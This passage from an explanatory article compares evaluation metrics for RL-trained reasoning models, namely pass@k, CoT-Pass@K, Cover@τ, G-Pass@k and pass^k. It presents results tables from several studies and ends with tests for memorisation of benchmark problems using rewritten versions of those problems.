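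The result holds on average, but an attempt that reaches the right answer by luck still earns the same reward as one with sound reasoning. The researchers ran the DAPO recipe themselves and examined training questions that the model had learned to answer correctly almost every time. After 400 steps, the judge approved the reasoning in only about 70% of the correct responses to the median question. A question gives GRPO no further training signal once every attempt succeeds, so GRPO can't remove the remaining flaws. A high pass@1 can therefore overstate how often a trained model reasons correctly.

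Wen and colleagues also measured the quality of the reasoning without the judge, by fine-tuning the base model on solutions from different stages of RLVR. Solutions from later stages produced higher pass@1 on AIME, and those from the final model nearly reproduced its score. The later solutions were therefore better training material, but they may have raised pass@1 by making existing abilities more reliable rather than by teaching new ones.

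### Setting a minimum success rate

Dragoi and colleagues deal with lucky answers by requiring a minimum success rate. Their metric, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model solves with probability at least τ on a single attempt. In the two-problem example from the first section, model A has a success rate of 0.5 on both problems, while model B has 0.98 on one and 0.02 on the other. Raising τ from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers A's Cover@τ from 1 to 0, while B's stays at 0.5.

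Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. For a single problem with success rate p,

1 − (1 − p)^k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) dτ,

where τ runs from 0 to p. Averaging over the benchmark gives

pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) × Cover@τ dτ,

with τ now running from 0 to 1. For k = 1, every threshold has the same weight, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. For k = 100, more than 99% of the weight is on thresholds below 0.05, so pass@100 depends almost entirely on whether the model can solve each problem occasionally.

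A model with higher Cover@τ at every threshold therefore also has higher pass@k at every k. So if two models' pass@k curves cross, their Cover@τ curves must cross too.

To see whether the new metric changes how methods rank, Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with five reinforcement learning methods. The first three columns of results are for integration problems from Reasoning Gym, after training on two kinds of algebra problem. The last three are averages over five tasks from OMEGA, a collection of generated mathematics problems, where the test problems differ in kind from the training problems.

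| Method | Integration, pass@1 | Integration, Cover@0.2 | Integration, Cover@0.8 | OMEGA, pass@1 | OMEGA, Cover@0.2 | OMEGA, Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49.7% | 55.7% | 39.7% | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| GRPO | 59.7% | 66.0% | 48.7% | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| GSPO | 56.1% | 57.7% | 48.0% | 18.0% | 20.3% | 15.4% |
| PPO | 57.9% | 60.0% | 55.7% | 18.4% | 22.7% | 13.7% |
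| KL-Cov | 58.6% | 62.0% | 56.3% | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |
| Unlikeliness | 44.0% | 51.7% | 34.0% | 17.0% | 20.9% | 11.9% |

On the integration problems, GRPO ranked first on pass@1 and Cover@0.2 but third on Cover@0.8. KL-Cov, which is designed to keep responses varied during training, ranked first on Cover@0.8. On OMEGA, KL-Cov led on all three measures, while GSPO rose from last among the trained models at τ = 0.2 to second at τ = 0.8. Some of these differences are small. The Cover@τ scores for integration are all multiples of 1/300, which suggests a test set of 300 problems. If so, KL-Cov led PPO by only two problems at τ = 0.8, but led GRPO by 23.

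Cover@τ excludes guessing only if the threshold is well above the guessing rate. On a four-option test, a random guesser has a success rate of 0.25 on every question, so its Cover@0.2 is 1. Estimates are also unreliable for problems near the threshold. With 16 attempts, a problem whose true success rate is 0.75 has about a 40% chance of appearing to meet a threshold of 0.8.

Unlike CoT-Pass@K, Cover@τ doesn't check whether the reasoning is valid. A high threshold excludes correct answers that the model reaches only once in a hundred attempts, whether by valid reasoning or by guessing.

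### When every attempt must succeed

Pass^k (the ^ is part of the name) is the probability that all k attempts at a problem succeed, averaged over the benchmark. For a single problem, it equals p^k, where p is the probability that one attempt succeeds. C(c, k)/C(n, k) is an unbiased estimate of this value from c successes in n attempts.

G-Pass@k, which Dragoi and colleagues credit to Liu and colleagues (2024), is the probability that at least a chosen share of k attempts succeed. It covers the cases between pass@k and pass^k. The table uses a share of 75%, or six out of eight attempts.

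| p on one problem | pass@8 | G-Pass@8, at least 6 of 8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.996 | 0.14 | 0.004 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

At p = 0.9, the model is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight attempts, but has less than an even chance of succeeding every time. Raising p to 0.99 barely changes pass@8 but more than doubles pass^8.

Pass@k and pass^k can also rank models in opposite orders. On a set of two problems, model A has a pass@8 of 0.996 and a pass^8 of 0.004, while model B has a pass@8 of 0.57 and a pass^8 of 0.43. B's pass^8 is higher because it is very reliable on one of the problems.

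The right metric therefore depends on how someone plans to use the model.

| Question | Metric | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| How often is a single response correct? | pass@1 | Doesn't show how success varies between problems |
| Will at least one of k attempts pass the verifier? | pass@k | Includes lucky guesses if the verifier checks only answers |
| Will at least one of k attempts have sound reasoning and a correct answer? | CoT-Pass@K | Depends on the judge |
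| How many problems can the model solve at a given success rate? | Cover@τ | Depends on the threshold and ignores rarer successes |
| Will most of k attempts succeed? | G-Pass@k | Depends on the share chosen |
| Will all k attempts succeed? | pass^k | Close to zero at large k unless p is close to 1 |

### Rewritten problems

A model can also answer correctly because it memorised the answer during training. Requiring repeated success doesn't detect this, since a model may give a memorised answer every time. One way to test for memorisation is to change the numbers in a problem so that the method stays the same but the answer changes.

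Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, tested models on 100 competition problems, 30 each from AIME 2025 and AIME 2026 and 40 from AMC 2023. For each problem, they made three versions with different numbers, three paraphrases and five translations. Each model made 48 attempts at the original and 16 at each rewritten version, for a total of 224 attempts per problem.

The table gives results for two base models, the same models after the researchers fine-tuned them on worked solutions, and the versions that Qwen released. The last column shows how often, across all 100 problems, a model solved each of the three paraphrases at least once in 16 attempts.

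| Model | pass@224 on AIME | All three paraphrases solved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 47% | 26% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 77% | 58% |
| Qwen3-4B, released | 90% | 84% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 55% | 33% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 83% | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B, released | 90% | 87% |

Pass@224 doesn't rule out memorisation, because it combines attempts at the original problem with attempts at the rewritten versions. A model that had memorised only the original answer would still get credit. The paraphrase results have a similar weakness, since paraphrasing doesn't change the answer. The versions with different numbers are a better test, and Li and colleagues report the same pattern of improvement on them.

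Qwen released these models in 2025, so they can't have memorised the AIME 2026 problems. A score of 90% means they solved 54 of the 60 AIME problems. Even if they had memorised all 30 from 2025, they must have solved at least 24 of the 30 from 2026. Random guessing would solve only about six of those 30 with 224 attempts at each, so neither memorisation nor uniform guessing can explain the score.

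These gains don't show the effect of RLVR, because Qwen trained the released versions by distillation from larger models. Li and colleagues also tested a DeepSeek mathematics model trained with GRPO. At large k it did no better than a version they had fine-tuned on worked solutions. It solved all three paraphrases of a problem about as often as that version did (20% of problems, compared with 21%). The two models had different fine-tuning data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of GRPO.

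Directly detecting memorised problems is harder. Li and colleagues overtrained models on 200 problems for up to 20 passes, then tried to tell those problems from unseen ones using the probabilities the models assigned to the correct answers. Given one training problem and one unseen problem, the method ranked them correctly only 51% to 65% of the time, where chance is 50%. A negative result from such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't memorised a benchmark.
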